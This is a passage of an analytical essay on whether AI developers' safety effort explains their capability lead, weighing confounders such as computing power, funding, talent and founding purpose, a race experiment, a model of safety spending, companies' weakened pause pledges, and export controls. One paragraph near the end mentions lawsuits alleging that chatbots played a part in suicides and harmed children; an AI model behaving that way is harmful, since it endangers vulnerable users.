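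Adjusting for a badly measured cause removes only part of its influence, so some of what remains may still be due to computing power. The adjustment can also remove too much. If Anthropic bought chips with revenue from its reputation for safety, those chips are a mediator, and adjusting for them removes part of the effect of its safety effort. Epoch AI's estimates leave out Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, so nobody can repeat the calculation for all nine developers on the same basis.

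### Money

Money buys chips and pays researchers, so it affects the lead indirectly through computing power and talent. It also pays for parts of safety effort that need few chips, such as outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and the staff who write safety frameworks. Perhaps most importantly, a company with years of cash in the bank can delay a release by three months, while one that needs a successful launch to raise its next round may not be able to.

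OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors and earn it from customers. The website Your AI Reference (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic's valuation had reached $965 billion by June, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, based on its filing for a planned stock market listing. In August, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of over $40 billion. Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July.

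The other three developers in the table have wealthy parent companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget item that is mostly shared AI research, close to OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. Meta earns more than $200 billion a year in revenue from advertising. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, values SpaceX at around $2 trillion.

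Backing alone doesn't determine which developer leads, partly because parent companies have other uses for their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google, DeepMind's parent, owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Meta owned more than OpenAI rented. But Google also serves cloud customers, including Anthropic, and Meta runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users. xAI rented out a data centre to a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month according to Your AI Reference. The five developers' computing totals therefore aren't independent, since DeepMind and xAI can't use the chips that Anthropic rents from Google and SpaceX.

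An analyst who adjusts for money has to choose which year's funding to use. Anthropic looks well funded in 2026, but Epoch AI puts its total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, on revenue of $4.5 billion. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing alone that year. Anthropic developed most of the models that made its reputation on a smaller budget than OpenAI's, and much of its money came after customers had seen them. Using 2026 funding to explain the capability of models from early 2026 would partly explain Anthropic's lead by money that the lead brought in. Funding from 2024 or early 2025 would be a better choice, and by that measure Anthropic did well for the money it had.

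Differences in wealth may also explain less about the ranking of the leading developers than about the gap between them and everyone else. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic as a case study and argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. If the top developers can all pay for the chips they can get, differences in wealth can't explain much of their ranking. Such differences could still explain why a company the size of Mistral has both a weaker model and a smaller safety programme.

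### Models that needed a fraction of the computing power

Capacity is also different from how a developer uses it. Epoch AI publishes estimates of how many arithmetic operations went into training some models, and labels each estimate with a confidence level.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | $5.0\times10^{26}$ | speculative | 147.1 |
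| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | $6.6\times10^{25}$ | speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | $5.8\times10^{24}$ | likely | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | $9.7\times10^{24}$ | likely | 149.7 |

xAI used about fifty times as many operations for Grok 4 as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, and got a slightly lower score. Some of that difference is due to time. DeepSeek released its model nine months later and could use everything the field had learned in between. Grok 4 and GPT-5 are a fairer comparison because they came out a month apart. Grok 4 took between seven and eight times as many operations and scored three points lower, although the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap. Both training figures are speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. It would have to be wrong by a factor of more than seven for Grok 4 to have used less.

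Models trained with nearly equal amounts of computation also differ in capability. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 both came out in December 2025, and their training took an estimated $4.2\times10^{24}$ and $4.4\times10^{24}$ operations, with both estimates labelled "likely". DeepSeek's model scored 146.6 and Z.ai's 143.8, a difference equal to more than two months of progress at the frontier. The companies are from the same country and have similar safety scores, so safety effort is not an obvious explanation. The difference could come from better data, training methods or choice of experiments, which depend largely on the researchers.

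### Talent

Researchers and chips are worth little without each other. In a model that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, progress in AI software is proportional to

$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research computing power})^{0.45}.$$

The exponents are an assumption, but they give an idea of how much talent might matter. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and training in 2025. Anthropic spent about 60 percent of its computing budget on training, which would correspond to about 720,000 H100-equivalents. To progress as fast as OpenAI, Anthropic would need $(900/720)^{0.45/0.55}\approx 1.2$ times the research labour, so a research staff 20 percent larger or more productive would make up for having fewer chips. Nobody could rule out such a difference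 from public information.

Talent can raise safety effort because safety work uses many of the same skills as building models. Someone who can train a large model is also better able to find out why it misbehaves, and an experienced engineering team can build safeguards faster. The clearest example is Anthropic. While at OpenAI, Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several colleagues from that work joined him in founding Anthropic. The company began with an unusual concern for safety and with some of the people who knew most about building large language models. The same people might still have made it a leading developer if they had had no interest in safety.

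Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta rank in the same order in Zeki's hiring figures as in the safety index, which makes it hard to separate the effect of talent from that of safety effort. SignalFire's retention rates match the index less closely, since DeepMind ranks well ahead of OpenAI. Both measures count people, so the departure of a chief scientist has the same weight as that of a new graduate.

Individual moves show that safety both draws people to a company and drives them away. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes leaving a foundation that funds AI safety work to help design the character of Anthropic's models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon, a researcher who had come from OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after four months. Coxon said that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The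 trade site VKTR lists other departures from Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research, wrote of having seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro joined OpenAI, and Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur left to start something new.

These cases are too few to show which company is gaining talent overall. Coxon's case also suggests that money gives employees a reason to stay. Anthropic's employees don't own any of their shares until they have worked there for six months, and Coxon left before then. According to Your AI Reference, Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in December 2025 to above OpenAI's $852 billion six months later, so most of its staff had a strong financial reason to stay, whatever they thought of its safety policies.

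According to Epoch AI, Meta spent $15 billion in 2025 to bring in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and Meta's own chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hand-delivered soup to researchers the company wanted to hire. He also promised the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Within a year, Meta had risen in both rankings. Its spending on staff and chips is a more plausible explanation for the better model than its better safety practices.

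### Founding purpose

Some people want to build the most capable AI because they worry about what it could do. They think someone will build it anyway, and would rather it be people who take the risks seriously. A founder who thinks this way will devote more to safety than most, and will also try hard to build the most capable models. Safety effort and capability would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

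The best inside account of this is *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* by Shaya Zarkesh, published on November 26, 2026. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before writing the letter. It describes Anthropic as founded on the sincere premise that the world would be better off if the people developing advanced AI understood its risks and were willing to make sacrifices to avoid them. But anyone who believes that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good has, in Zarkesh's words, "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead".

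According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Anthropic also removed its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, which Zarkesh attributes to competitive pressure. In the letter, Zarkesh also credits the company for making sacrifices by delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety.

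A founding purpose can therefore have one effect between companies and another within one company over time. Anthropic may have both more safety effort and a stronger wish to lead than a developer with no such purpose, but that wish may also have weakened particular safety commitments at Anthropic. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for decisions that could put the company behind. This is good evidence that people at Anthropic believed restraint would reduce its lead, but they could have been wrong. The letter is also the view of one person, who left partly because of these doubts.

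Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that Mowshowitz read, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the company's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board, and the seven founders will together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Because the purpose has legal force and the founders keep much of the control, it could plausibly influence the company's decisions for years.

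In the same filing, Anthropic ties its purpose to being at the frontier. Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as having AI build better AI. In his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and does not intend to slow down alone. He also thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has an obvious reason to play down that willingness in a document written to sell shares, and a reason to play it up in an essay written to attract safety researchers.

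Purpose is even harder to adjust for than talent, because nobody can measure how sincerely a founder holds it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that was supposed to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when Google bought the company in 2014. These two and Anthropic are the top three on both safety and capability, as one would expect if purpose drove both. But a stated purpose doesn't guarantee safety effort. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI out of concern about the dangers of AI and later founded xAI, which has the lowest safety score of the five American developers.

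### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

In a *sensitivity analysis*, an analyst calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to erase a result, then judges whether one that strong is likely to exist. In a famous early example, from 1959, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues responded to scientists who had suggested that a hidden trait caused people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. They pointed out that smokers had about nine times nonsmokers' risk of lung cancer, so the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers to explain the difference, and nobody knew of such a trait.

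For AI developers, suppose that talent is the hidden cause. Let $a$ be its correlation with safety effort and $b$ its correlation with capability, both after adjusting for computing power. Applying the partial correlation formula a second time gives

$$\text{remaining correlation} = \frac{r_{SL\cdot C}-ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}.$$

The result disappears when $ab$ equals $r_{SL\cdot C}$, which is 0.87 with the ranks. If talent were equally correlated with safety effort and capability, each correlation would have to be 0.93. To hide a real negative effect of caution on capability, the correlations would have to be stronger still. The table also shows how strong they would have to be for the true correlation between safety effort and capability to be −0.5.

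| | Ranks | Actual scores | Actual scores, with Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation after adjusting for computing power | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Strength of hidden cause ($a=b$) that reduces it to 0 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Strength of hidden cause ($a=b$) that turns it into −0.5 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Talent could be as strongly correlated with safety and capability, after the adjustment for computing power, as computing power itself is. In the ranks, computing power correlates at 0.7 with safety and 0.9 with capability. Adjusting for an equally strong talent factor would still leave a correlation of 0.76 between safety and capability, so a second influence as large as computing power could not explain away the rank result. In the actual scores, computing power correlates at 0.76 with safety and 0.68 with capability. Adjusting for a talent factor of that strength would change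 the remaining correlation between safety and capability from 0.44 to −0.15.

The same arithmetic applies to any hidden cause, including talent and founding purpose acting together. Anthropic's founders brought both, and the combined factor could quite plausibly have a correlation of 0.67 with both safety effort and capability, perhaps even 0.79. A correlation of 0.93 would be extraordinary for almost anything. But the version of the analysis that requires 0.93 uses ranks, and its result would disappear without any hidden cause if Anthropic had slightly more chips than DeepMind.

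## How success can pay for safety, and safety can bring success

A lead can itself raise safety effort, so safety effort and capability could rise together even without a hidden cause such as talent. A developer that is six months ahead can spend three months on testing and still be first, while one that trails by a month may feel that it can't spare a week. Success also brings in revenue, which pays for safety researchers and the chips they use. Careful developers would then tend to be ahead even if their care hadn't helped them get there.

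Suppose, in an invented case, that safety effort has no effect on the lead $L$, but that each unit of lead raises safety effort $S$ by half a unit. Then $S=0.5L+V$, where $V$ is everything else that influences safety effort. $L$ and $V$ are independent, and each has a variance of 1. An analyst who takes safety effort for the cause and fits a straight line will find a slope of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(L,S)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}=\frac{0.5}{0.5^2+1}=0.4.$$

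Each unit of safety effort appears to add 0.4 units of lead, although its true effect is zero. The correlation is 0.45, about half of the 0.92 among the nine developers. For lead's effect on safety effort to produce a correlation of 0.92 by itself, each unit of lead would have to add about 2.35 units of safety effort.

Safety effort and lead may also affect each other. Let $L=\beta S+U$, where $U$ also has a variance of 1, and keep the equation for $S$. The observed slope is then $(\beta+0.5)/1.25$. If each unit of safety effort reduces the lead by 0.3 units ($\beta=-0.3$), the observed slope is still positive, at 0.16. It is negative only if each unit of effort reduces the lead by more than half a unit. Comparing developers with equal resources would remove the part of this feedback that runs through money, but not the part that comes from feeling secure.

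The safety index comes out only twice a year, so it is hard to tell whether a developer's lead or its safety effort changed first. Meta, for instance, rose in both rankings between the same two editions.

### A race in the laboratory

An experiment can show how people behave when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them to play rival companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and also earned them more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2.

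The winner could still suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, and that players' general attitude to risk would influence how often they chose unsafe development. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in both groups, and 64 percent of the time in a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which the researchers added later. Players' choices in a separate gambling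 task did not predict who would take risks in the race.

The finding about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. "Exploratory" means the researchers had not committed to the analysis in advance. The table gives the factor by which each additional step ahead multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice, calculated from the coefficients of the most detailed regression. A factor below 1 means players who were ahead were more careful.

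| Player's last choice | Opponent's last choice | Factor per step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.74 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.92 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 1.19 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 1.23 |

The expected pattern appears only among players who had just made a safe choice. The evidence is weak even for the first row, with a p-value of 0.048 that rises to 0.113 when the regression leaves out each player's opening move. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the more common situation, those who were ahead were if anything less careful. In a simpler regression with one average effect for everyone, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe choices.

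This is probably because risk-taking and position in the race affect each other. Unsafe choices move a player forward by design, so habitual risk-takers tend to be ahead, and winners did choose unsafe development more often than losers. That pattern hides any tendency of players to play more safely once they are ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their estimates are associations and do not isolate the effect of one round on the next. A later experiment could separate the two effects by giving a randomly chosen player a two-step head start.

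Players also responded to each other. In the simpler regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had made one. In the researchers' preplanned analysis, which allows for differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high for players who had just played safe themselves (p = 0.057).

The game is also very different from the AI industry. It has two players, lasts about nine rounds and puts only the winner's own earnings at risk, whereas an AI accident could harm many other people. Everyone in the experiment faced a rival, so it can't show how much more careful people would be without one. Because the game's rules make unsafe development faster, the experiment provides no evidence on whether safety slows a real developer down. It offers weak support for the idea that a lead makes people careful, and somewhat better support for the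 idea that carelessness spreads between rivals.

### When cheaper computing power makes a race safer

Players in the experiment had no budget to divide. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. A developer that spends $X_p$ on performance and $X_s$ on safety reaches

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta},$$

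where $p$ is its performance and $s$ is its odds of not causing a disaster. ($\beta$ is an exponent in this model, and no longer the effect of safety effort.) A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, which costs everybody.

The key quantity, $\theta$, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. At $\theta=0$, a powerful system is as easy to make safe as a weak one. Jensen and colleagues also allow negative values, for markets where a product must be safe to count as good. Their example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy if it crashed often.

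Suppose computing power becomes cheaper and every developer doubles its spending on both performance and safety. This multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. The odds improve if $\theta$ is below $\alpha/\beta$ and worsen if it is above. With $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and starting odds of 4 to 1, a developer's risk of causing a disaster is 20 percent. Doubling both reduces the risk to about 17 percent if $\theta=0.5$, but raises it to about 26 percent if $\theta=2$. Developers may also change how they divide their computing power, but Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when they allow for this, as long as all developers are alike.

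When $\theta=2$, developers put twice as much computing power into safety but are still less safe, because the danger from their systems has grown faster than the safety work can offset it. Safety effort and safety can therefore move in opposite directions, and a rich developer may well have both the industry's largest safety team and its riskiest model.

The model also gives a reason to doubt that safety effort rises steadily with the lead. If one developer gets computing power at a large enough discount, its rivals can hardly compete, so it can make its system almost perfectly safe. But a moderate discount can make the race more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues find that this often happens even when the discount goes to a developer that is somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival, because the rival reduces its safety effort to keep up. A narrow lead may therefore make the race more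 dangerous while a large one makes it safer, and the leading AI developers have mostly had narrow leads.

Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically for many parameter values but did not prove them. They also note that the result about large discounts depends on a prize of fixed size. A developer that earns more from a better model, or wants powerful AI for its own sake, would have a reason to keep improving performance after its rivals dropped out. AI companies seem closer to this case, because their customers pay for better models regardless of which company is second.

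### How much success actually pays for

The most direct test of whether success pays for safety would be to compare each developer's safety budget before and after its fortunes changed, but no developer publishes the necessary figures. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Z.ai answered "10+". Anthropic and Meta described their teams without giving a number, and OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects without saying how many people worked on them.

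The best-known figure on computing power for safety comes from OpenAI, which promised in July 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on the control of AI systems smarter than people. The team broke up in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI was the most successful AI company in the world at the time, so a lack of success can't have caused the shortage. Competition for chips inside the company could have, and success makes that competition worse if customer demand grows faster than data centre capacity.

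OpenAI is one clear case of commercial success paying for safety. After the company restructured in 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held a large stake in it. The foundation has since committed $25 billion to health and to "technical solutions to AI resilience". According to OpenAI's answers in the same survey, the foundation plans to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. It has this money only because investors value OpenAI so highly. But the survey doesn't include the amount set aside for resilience, and much of that amount will go to outside research and standards instead of to making OpenAI's own models safe.

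xAI is a counterexample. It has a parent company worth far more than most of its competitors, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Money makes a large safety effort possible, and a developer still has to want one.

A growing company can also spend more on safety while giving it a smaller share of its resources. If the company grows from 1,000 employees to 5,000 and its safety staff from 100 to 250, the share of staff working on safety halves. Reverse causation would therefore make success correlate positively with the size of the safety staff, but might make it correlate negatively with their share of all staff.

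### Pledges that depend on rivals

Companies' written commitments show more clearly that competition influences safety effort. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the protections each required. If a model reached a level before the protections were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause.

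In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally" because, if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

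Under an appendix to the policy, Anthropic's safety effort is meant to rise with its own lead and with its rivals' safety effort. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match or exceed those measures, again by delaying if necessary.

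The rule about leading may rarely apply. "Highly capable" refers to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November amendment to Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company determined that it had met its threshold for this, based on what it expects from future models. But the rule also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, which Anthropic would have trouble finding because the leader changes every few weeks.

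Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the rule. It also includes the company's statement, first added in April, that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in late November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic was at or near the front at the time, so the pause fits the idea that a lead lets a company accept delay. The pause fits equally well with the idea that Anthropic's founding purpose would have led it to pause even from second or third place.

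Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made commitments conditional. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and keeps the overall risk from rising meaningfully. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In the Summer 2026 safety index, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause, and that some of them had cited competitors when doing so.

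Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A less worried panel might have called some of the changes clarifications, but Anthropic's change is clear from the wording.

The four companies that weakened their pledges are also the top four on both safety and capability. This is weak evidence against the idea that success makes developers careful, because only companies that have made pledges can weaken them, and Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have never published a full safety framework. The weakened pledges are better evidence that close competition reduces what leaders are willing to promise.

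Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen". So the company changed its policy because of a situation it expected but had not yet observed. If that expectation is wrong, competition has reduced safety commitments unnecessarily.

A pledge is only a rough measure of safety effort. Anthropic weakened its promises in February, but during the same year it delayed a large training run, moved researchers to safety and paused releases. An analyst who measured effort by the strictness of written policies would have recorded a fall in a year when actual effort may have risen.

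### What a safety record wins and loses

More people have argued that safety brings success than have measured it. The best figures available are for staff moves, where Anthropic hires far more people from its rivals than it loses to them. Amodei writes that he tries to make use of this by asking candidates who join because of a responsible practice to explain that to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

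If Amodei is right, the advantage tends to disappear. Suppose that publishing detailed risk reports wins a developer ten good researchers a year. Once its rivals publish such reports too, the reports no longer give researchers a reason to choose one company over another. The practice has made the industry safer and affected hiring, but a comparison of companies would not show the effect on hiring, because they all publish reports. A developer that stopped might now lose researchers. It is therefore hard to define a single effect of safety effort on a developer's lead, because the effect depends on what its rivals are doing.

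The evidence on customers is weaker. Amodei claims only that a similar process happens "sometimes" with them. Businesses may choose Anthropic because they want a model that behaves predictably, which safety training may help with, or because they want one that writes good code. Sales figures can't show which of these reasons led to a purchase. A better test would offer buyers two models of equal quality and price from developers with different safety records, but no developer has published such a test.

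It is even harder to tell whether investors reward safety. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's stock market filing lists damage to Amodei's reputation as a risk to shareholders, alongside the dangers of its own technology. Lawyers put almost every risk into such lists, but this entry at least suggests that the company considers its public standing worth money. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety in the filing, which would be odd if investors paid more for a cautious company.

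Caution can also lose a developer business. In early 2026 Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI is committed to deploying its systems for the military "without ideological constraints". A limit that reassures a hospital or a bank may put off a defence ministry, so the commercial value of caution depends on which customers a developer wants. Limits on how customers use a model are also different from the work of making the model safe, and the two could have opposite effects on revenue.

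Carelessness also costs companies money, though so far the amounts have been small for the largest ones. One of the institute's reviewers mentioned incidents with Meta's companion chatbots and a jury finding of $375 million against the company over children's safety. Meta earns that much in less than a day. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits over suicides in which their chatbots allegedly played a part. Damages on the scale of Meta's would not change any developer's position, but a large loss of customers' trust might.

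This evidence makes it plausible that safety effort helps with hiring, and possible that it helps with some customers. It doesn't show how large either benefit is. Most of it comes from one company, whose chief executive stands to gain if people believe that safety helps business.

### Why adjusting for revenue can hide the benefit

If safety effort does win customers, their payments are a mediator, and adjusting for revenue hides the benefit. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Each unit of safety effort $S$ directly costs a developer 0.5 units of lead, because it takes researchers away from capability work. But each unit also brings in 0.8 units of revenue $M$, and each unit of revenue adds 1 unit of lead. Talent $T$, which is independent of safety effort, increases both revenue and the lead:

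$$M = 0.8S + T, \qquad L = -0.5S + M + T.$$

The total effect of one unit of safety effort is $-0.5+0.8=+0.3$, so caution helps this developer stay ahead. One might expect an analyst who holds revenue fixed to find the direct effect of −0.5. The actual result is worse. Substituting $T=M-0.8S$ into the equation for the lead gives

$$L = 2M - 1.3S,$$

so among developers with equal revenue, each unit of safety effort appears to cost 1.3 units of lead.

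Suppose two companies each have 2 units of revenue. The careful one has a safety effort of 2 and talent of 0.4, which gives it a lead of $-1+2+0.4=1.4$. The careless one has no safety effort and talent of 2, which gives it a lead of 4. Without its safety effort, the careful company would have had only 0.4 units of revenue and a lead of 0.8. Its safety effort therefore raised its lead by 0.6, even though comparing the two companies makes safety effort look harmful.

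The comparison is misleading because it matches companies that reached the same revenue in different ways. If care attracts customers, a careless company that earns as much as a careful one must have some other advantage. Here that advantage is talent, which also directly improves the company's models. Adjusting for revenue therefore creates a link between low safety effort and high talent that doesn't exist among developers in general.

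An analyst who could measure talent and adjust for it as well would recover the direct effect of −0.5. This is the effect safety effort would have if it brought in no additional money. But a developer that wants to know whether caution will lose it the lead needs the total effect, which includes the effect of the customers it would win.

### One variable in two roles

Researchers can adjust for resources that cause safety effort and leave out resources that result from it. This works if each resource is only a cause or only a result, but computing power is both, in different years.

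Imagine a developer that builds a reputation for safety in 2024. Partly because of it, customers arrive in 2025, and their payments allow the developer to rent more chips by the end of that year. In 2026 the chips make it easier to pay for another round of safety work, and they also help to produce a better model:

$$\text{safety}_{2024} \rightarrow \text{chips}_{2025} \rightarrow \text{safety}_{2026}, \qquad \text{chips}_{2025} \rightarrow \text{lead}_{2026}.$$

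A developer's chips in 2025 are a mediator of the effect of its 2024 safety effort, so an analyst estimating that effect should not adjust for them. The same chips confound the effect of its 2026 safety effort, and estimating that effect requires adjusting for them. A single regression on both years' safety effort therefore gets the earlier effect wrong if it includes the chips and the later effect wrong if it omits them.

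Medical researchers know this problem from the treatment of HIV. Doctors gave drugs to patients whose immune cell counts were low, the drugs raised the counts, and the new counts influenced the next treatment decision. The statistician James Robins developed methods for such cases from the 1980s on. In one, the analyst estimates how likely each patient was to get the treatment they got, given their history up to that point, and gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely. In the weighted data, past cell counts no longer predict treatment, so the analyst doesn't have to hold them fixed. But the method requires many patients with similar histories and different treatments, and a record of everything that influenced the doctors. A few years of patchy data on nine developers can't meet those requirements.

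The safety index makes the problem worse because its grades mix safety work from before and after a developer had its current chips. A developer's score for June 2026 reflects whistleblower policies, research programmes and testing routines built up over several years. Adjusting the five American developers' scores for their computing power in December 2025 therefore removed some confounding and possibly some of the benefit of earlier safety effort.

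Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came to about 46 percent of its expenses, so customers can have paid for at most that share of its spending. If half of them came because of its safety record, which is a generous assumption, their payments covered less than a quarter of the spending. Investors covered what revenue did not. Some of them probably invested because customers were coming, which would increase the share due to safety, but much of their money would likely have gone to any company with the same models. On these assumptions, most of Anthropic's computing power in 2025 was not a result of its reputation for safety, and an analyst who ignored computing power would make a larger mistake than one who adjusted for it. That may no longer be true by late 2026, with revenue more than ten times as high.

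## Export controls, home country and open release

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The restrictions have little to do with how careful a developer is, but they leave Chinese developers with fewer chips than similar American companies. Chinese developers therefore train weaker models and have less computing power for safety tests. They also work under Chinese rules, which differ from the practices that the safety index rewards. Low capability and low safety grades can then appear together even if neither causes the other. Three of the nine graded developers (Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek) are Chinese, and none is in the top four of either ranking.

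### The controls and the missing chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and a year later it tightened the rules (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026). Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on one of them, the H800 (RAND, *DeepSeek's Lesson*, 2025). Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of another of these chips, the H20, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the H20. It eased that restriction in July, but the Chinese government then limited imports. Washington has since begun licensing exports of a stronger chip, the H200, to China, provided they don't reduce the supply for American customers (Epoch AI, *AI chip components documentation*).

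Nobody can observe how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, so estimates of the loss are indirect. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the AI computing power sold since 2022 at about 10 percent, including chips made in China, and the US share at 72 percent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so three million of them would roughly double ChinaTalk's total. If Chinese companies would have bought that many, the controls were withholding about as much computing power as China had.

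Developers describe the shortage in similar terms. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions in May 2026, and a transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed leaked in July. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), which reproduces the transcript, warns that speech-recognition software produced it and that some numbers may be wrong. In the version published in Wallstreetcn's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, Liang says that DeepSeek chooses its model sizes according to the chips it has. He attributes even the talent gap to a lack of computing power, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports Liang's estimate that China is six to 18 months behind the US.

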